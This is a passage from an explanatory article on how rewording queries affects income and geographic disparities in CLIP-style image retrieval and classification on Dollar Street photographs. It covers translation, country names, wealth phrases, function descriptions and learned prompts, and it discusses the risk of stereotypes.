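However, a reworded query can recover a photograph without the model matching the object any better. A search returns a fixed number of images, so the new query can let in photographs from poor homes by pushing out photographs from rich ones.

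In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (published in 2025), Nwatu and colleagues changed the default prompt, such as "This is a photo of cutlery", in three ways. They translated it, added a country's name ("from Cameroon") or added a phrase about wealth ("from a poor country"). Their main model, NLLB-CLIP-SigLIP, supports 201 languages and combines SigLIP's image encoder with a text encoder from NLLB, a translation model. They again measured recall.

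### Translating the query

Translating queries from English lowered recall of lower-income images for most countries, even though people may caption pictures of their kitchens in another language, such as Swahili in Tanzania. Nwatu and colleagues machine-translated the prompts into each country's most widely used language other than English. Across 39 countries, average recall for lower-income images fell from 30.3% to 26.9%. It fell in 35 countries and rose by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in the other four: Burkina Faso (with French), Nigeria (Hausa), Pakistan (Urdu) and Tanzania (Swahili).

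The researchers also tested all 40 languages on the whole collection:

| Quartile | Recall, English | Recall, average of 40 languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 22.4 | 20.2 | −2.2 |
| Low-mid | 35.9 | 31.0 | −4.9 |
| Up-mid | 45.6 | 37.8 | −7.8 |
| Rich | 43.6 | 36.1 | −7.5 |

The gap between the rich and poor quartiles narrowed from 21.2 to 15.9 points, yet both groups did worse.

None of the 40 languages raised recall for the poor quartile above the English figure. Hindi came closest at 22.2%, while Ewe reached only 14.7% and Mongolian 13.7%. Bad translations probably explain some of the worst results, since the software translates into Ewe and Mongolian much less accurately than into French. But French queries found only 21.7% of the images from poor homes, so good translation was not enough to beat English.

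In 24 of the 39 countries, at least one other language beat English on lower-income images, but it was usually one that few people there speak. With 28 languages to choose from, the best one will often beat English by chance.

Translating the query hurt a second multilingual model even more, lowering its score from 24.9% to 18.3% across 25 countries. Newer models may handle other languages better. Translating the training captions narrowed the income gap in classification and raised average accuracy, but translating the query has not had that benefit so far.

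### Adding the name of a country

Naming the country where a photograph was taken in the query had a much larger effect, raising average recall for lower-income images from 29.5% to 41.2%. Recall rose in 38 of 42 countries, all except Bolivia, Brazil, Jordan and the United States. In Vietnam, it rose from 32.6% to 51.5%.

Some of the recovered photographs looked very different from standard examples of their topic. Adding "Burundi" or "Cameroon" to the query for toilets retrieved pit latrines that the default query had missed, and adding "Liberia" or "Cameroon" to the query for "toilet paper" retrieved photographs of leaves.

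The measure makes these queries look better than they are, though. A search for stoves from Vietnam returns 445 images, the same number as a search for all stoves, although the average country has only about seven. The results can therefore include many Vietnamese kitchens and still have room for many mistakes. The 41.2% also combines 42 sets of searches, one for each country, while the 29.5% comes from a single set, so getting the higher recall for every country would require looking through far more results.

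#### Naming one country for the whole collection

Nwatu and colleagues also measured how each country's name affected recall for all homes, wherever they were. In the paper's main table, naming a poor country gives a recall of 31.2% for poor homes (up 9.7 points) and 21.9% for rich ones (down 22.5 points). But the table's baseline for the default query is inconsistent. For poor homes, it works out to 21.5% in one row and 25.0% in another. The discrepancy is in both the preprint and the published version.

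The appendix lists results for each country against a single baseline. Averaging them reproduces the changes in the main table but gives somewhat different levels of recall:

| Country named in the query | Poor homes | Rich homes | Rich minus poor | Average of all four quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 36.9 |
| Low-income (8 countries) | 32.1 | 21.1 | −11.0 | 27.2 |
| Lower-middle-income (28) | 26.6 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 28.8 |
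| Upper-middle-income (13) | 24.8 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 29.7 |
| High-income (14) | 20.3 | 38.0 | 17.7 | 32.2 |

Naming a low-income country in the query makes recall higher for poor homes than for rich ones. But recall falls for rich homes by more than twice as much as it rises for poor homes, and average recall drops by almost 10 points. Because precision equals recall in this measure, the share of wrong results rises from about 63% to about 73%.

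Adding the name of a lower-middle-income country to the query almost equalizes recall for the poor and rich quartiles, but average recall is 8 points lower than without a country name.

The object's name must still strongly influence the results of these queries, which do not simply return any image that looks poor. If "stove from Burundi" returned 445 random photographs from the poor quartile, which contains about 9,600, it would find only about 5% of that quartile's stoves, whereas average recall for poor homes is 32%.

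However, the names seem to work partly as descriptions of poverty. Names of African countries raised recall for lower-income African images by an average of 9.4 points but lowered it for higher-income African images by 5.4. If the names had conveyed only location, recall should have risen for both groups.

Outside Africa, adding the name of a country on the right continent was not enough to improve recall for lower-income images. Asian country names lowered recall for lower-income Asian images by 2.2 points on average, and names from the Americas lowered it by 1.7 points for lower-income images from the Americas. European names made almost no difference for lower-income European images. Naming the photograph's own country did help in most cases, so the searcher may need to know the exact country.

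### Adding words about wealth

A phrase such as "from a poor country" requires less knowledge than a country's name. Nwatu and colleagues tried several such phrases, as well as phrases about rich places and neutral ones such as "a country" or "a home". The table gives average recall for lower-income images across 39 countries. Multilingual CLIP accepts queries in many languages.

| Model | Default | Own country | "Poor" phrases | "Rich" phrases | Neutral phrases |
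|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-CLIP-SigLIP | 30.3 | 41.6 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
| Multilingual CLIP | 22.2 | 44.9 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 25.4 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 28.3 |

The phrases about poverty helped all three models, but much less than country names did. With OpenAI's CLIP, phrases about poverty added 4.6 points, neutral phrases added 2.9, and phrases about rich places added 2.7. More than half of the benefit therefore did not depend on mentioning poverty.

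Nwatu and colleagues suggest that a default query such as "toilet" represents the standard object in a rich home, and that any extra words move the query away from that standard. Words like "from a home" might also help because they suit household photographs. Extra words do not always improve recall, however. Neutral phrases slightly reduced it for NLLB-CLIP-SigLIP, though neither this change nor the one from "rich" phrases was statistically significant.

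For that model, phrases about poverty raised recall by 7.2 points in the poor quartile and lowered it by 15.7 points in the rich quartile. These averages are rough because they weight groups of countries equally, even though the groups have different numbers of photographs, and compare them all with one baseline. Recall changed in the same directions as it did with names of poor countries, and rich homes lost more than poor homes gained.

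### Asking for a function

Another approach is to describe what an object is for, which does not require the searcher to know where a family lives or how much it earns. Nwatu and colleagues compared the results of queries that used the topics' names, such as "bed", with those of queries that used function descriptions from *Culture Affordance Atlas*, such as "object that provides a place to sleep".

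For each topic, the researchers calculated

gap reduction = (income gap when the query gives the name) − (income gap when the query gives the function)

where the income gap is recall for higher-income images minus recall for lower-income images. The median reduction was 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for a large SigLIP 2 model, so the approach also works with a newer contrastive model.

CLIP's average alignment score also varied less with income, with the slope falling from 0.004 to 0.002. The analysis used nine income ranges, each covering about a doubling of income. If the slope is the change in average score from one range to the next, the difference between the lowest and highest ranges fell from about 0.032 to about 0.016.

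Prompts that describe an object's function retrieved photographs of stoves from homes in Bangladesh ($85 a month) and Cameroon ($137) that the query "stove" had missed. The prompt "an object that provides a way to access drinking water" also retrieved photographs of water sources in Burundi and Malawi. Darkness or a lack of detail therefore cannot have made these photographs impossible to retrieve. This supports the label view, because describing the object's use matched the photographs better than naming it did.

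#### The cost in recall

Overall recall was lower with function prompts than with names. If the gap also narrowed, recall for higher-income images must have fallen, but recall for lower-income images could have risen or fallen.

A search for "dishwasher" returned three dishwashers and two photographs of people doing dishes. When the prompt instead gave the function, "an object that cleans dishes and utensils", CLIP's five best matches were a dishwashing brush, a hairbrush, a toothbrush and two photographs of cooking utensils. As with "get water", CLIP seems to have responded to separate words, such as "utensils", which helps explain the loss. All five wrong images for the function prompt came from homes on at least $722 a month, so function prompts do not always favor poor homes.

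Other descriptions were too vague. For "toilet paper", the function was "an object that provides a means to clean oneself", which also fits soap or a shower. In Dollar Street, a photograph labeled "soap" counts as wrong for this query, even though it matches the description. Some of the lost recall therefore comes from the query or the scoring rather than the model.

#### Combining the name and the function

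Nwatu and colleagues got better results when the query included both the object's name and its function, as in "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". The slope of CLIP's scores against income became −0.0002, which is practically flat. Recall rose markedly in the lower income quartiles and fell slightly in the higher ones.

Including the object's name along with its function is a better compromise than using the function alone, because the name still identifies the object. Recall still varied with income, though less than before. Nwatu and colleagues describe the disparities as eliminated, but that applies to the average scores.

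It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the function itself. If the name and the function simply balanced each other, the combined slope would lie between their separate slopes, but it does not. The combined prompts are more specific than either part, but they are also longer, and even neutral phrases improved CLIP's recall for lower-income images. A comparison with equally long prompts that do not mention a function would help separate these effects. However, *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that padding captions with extra sentences consistently worsens retrieval, especially for SigLIP models.

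### The same words in classification

Classification is a cleaner test of whether extra words help a model recognize an object. In retrieval, adding "from Vietnam" to the query can raise the score of any photograph that looks Vietnamese, which leaves fewer places in the results for photographs from elsewhere. When classification labels all include the country, as in "stove in Vietnam" and "refrigerator in Vietnam", recognizing Vietnam alone doesn't help the model choose between them.

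Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, carried out this test on 95 types of Dollar Street object. They told the classifier which country each photograph came from and tried four kinds of prompt:

- a general description of the object by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI;
- the country's name;
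- a description by GPT-3 of what the object looks like in that country;
- the country's name together with the country-specific description.

To get the country-specific descriptions, they gave GPT-3 the example of a Japanese bathtub, which is short, deep and often wooden. Each description had several parts, and a label's score was the average of the photograph's alignment scores with all of them. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder, averaged over the types of object:

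| Prompt | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name only | 64.3 | 46.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 |
| General description | 64.2 | 48.8 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
| Country name | 63.9 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| Country-specific description | 65.2 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Country name and description | 65.5 | 50.8 | 56.0 | 59.7 |

The combined prompt raised accuracy for Africa by 3.9 points and narrowed the gap with Europe from 17.4 to 14.7 points. A general description that did not mention a country produced about half of the gain for Africa. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, the combined prompt raised accuracy by 1.6 points for Africa and 1.7 points for Europe, so the gap did not narrow.

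Both studies tested country names with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. In retrieval, country names raised recall for lower-income images from 25.4% to 45.0%. In classification, they raised accuracy from 43.7% to 45.2% for Africa and from 51.7% to 52.1% overall. The studies used different images and topics, but that can hardly explain such a large difference in gains.

Adding a country name to the query most likely improves retrieval mainly by ranking photographs from that country higher, and only slightly by improving the match between an object and its name. Many of the missed photographs were evidently close enough to the query to be found once fewer pictures from other countries ranked above them. A substantial part of the retrieval gap may therefore come from other pictures outranking these photographs, in addition to any failure to recognize the objects.

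Most photographs from poor homes were still missed. The country names that worked best for that quartile, Ethiopia and Rwanda, raised recall to only 33.4%. The embeddings of the missed photographs may lack the necessary information, or nobody may have tried the right words. Even when rewording works, it doesn't explain why the original query failed. If the text embedding for "stove" suits rich homes, that may be because the training captions mostly accompanied pictures of such homes.

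### Choosing the words without knowing the home

Someone who searches for "stove" usually has no particular country in mind. If a search engine automatically added a country to the query, its choice of country would determine which homes the results favored.

Moayeri and colleagues tried many descriptions at once, using lists of variations for each object. The lists cover various countries and income levels, so the user does not have to say where the photograph was taken. With CLIP, the descriptions helped the worst-served income group more than random words did. With BLIP-2, another vision-language model, they raised that group's accuracy from 31.9% to 32.8%, while random words raised it to 33.1%. Gains this small are therefore weak evidence that the descriptions' content matters.

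Another solution is to learn a prompt. Buettner and colleagues replaced the words around an object's name with four lists of numbers and adjusted these to improve classification, while CLIP's encoders stayed fixed. All the training photographs came from Europe. To keep the prompt from suiting only European objects, they used country names and GPT-3's descriptions to calculate an average text embedding of each object across 49 other countries. Training then minimized

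classification loss + 4 × (1 − average similarity to the 49-country embeddings)

where the similarity is the cosine similarity between the learned embedding of each object and its 49-country average. The second term penalizes prompts that move too far from how the objects are described elsewhere.

This method raised accuracy by 3.4 points for low-income homes, 1.5 for medium-income homes and 0.7 for high-income homes, compared with a similar method that stays close to CLIP's ordinary prompts. Unlike adding country names to retrieval queries, it narrowed the income gap without lowering accuracy for richer homes. But it requires labeled training photographs, and it was tested on classification, so the gains might not carry over to search.

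#### The risk of stereotypes

All these methods depend on what models associate with a country. In GPT-3's descriptions of homes, "mud" and "bright colors" appeared mostly for African countries, while "balcony" appeared for European and Asian ones. Buettner and colleagues also found that the text embeddings of two countries' objects tended to differ more when the countries were further apart in human development (a correlation of 0.45 with the combined prompts). Some of this reflects real differences between homes, but they warn that CLIP may exaggerate those differences and that GPT-3's descriptions may be wrong or biased.

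Such associations can be strong in image generators. In *GeoDiv* (2026), 77% of generated pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved one. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examines systems that rewrite a user's prompt before generating a picture. These systems added words such as "snow" and "birch" to prompts about Finland, even when the topic was politics or family life. A search engine that used a language model to expand its queries could have the same problem.

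*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) tested 27 countries and found that naming the country made generated images more representative of it in every case. Adding a country name to a search query may similarly retrieve photos of local objects that the default query misses.

A search engine can only return existing photographs, but it can rank those with dirt roads first. Recall fell for higher-income African homes, which suggests that this happens. A student who searched for "kitchen from Nigeria" might see more Nigerian kitchens than with "kitchen" alone, but too few from Nigeria's richer homes.

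Nwatu and colleagues recommend their prompts for specialized uses, such as finding images of lower-income households to balance a training dataset. Such datasets already contain many photographs of rich homes, so retrieving fewer of those matters less, and people can check the results before using them. They advise against using the prompts to favor one group in services meant for everyone, and they note that no prompt can find photographs that the collection doesn't contain.
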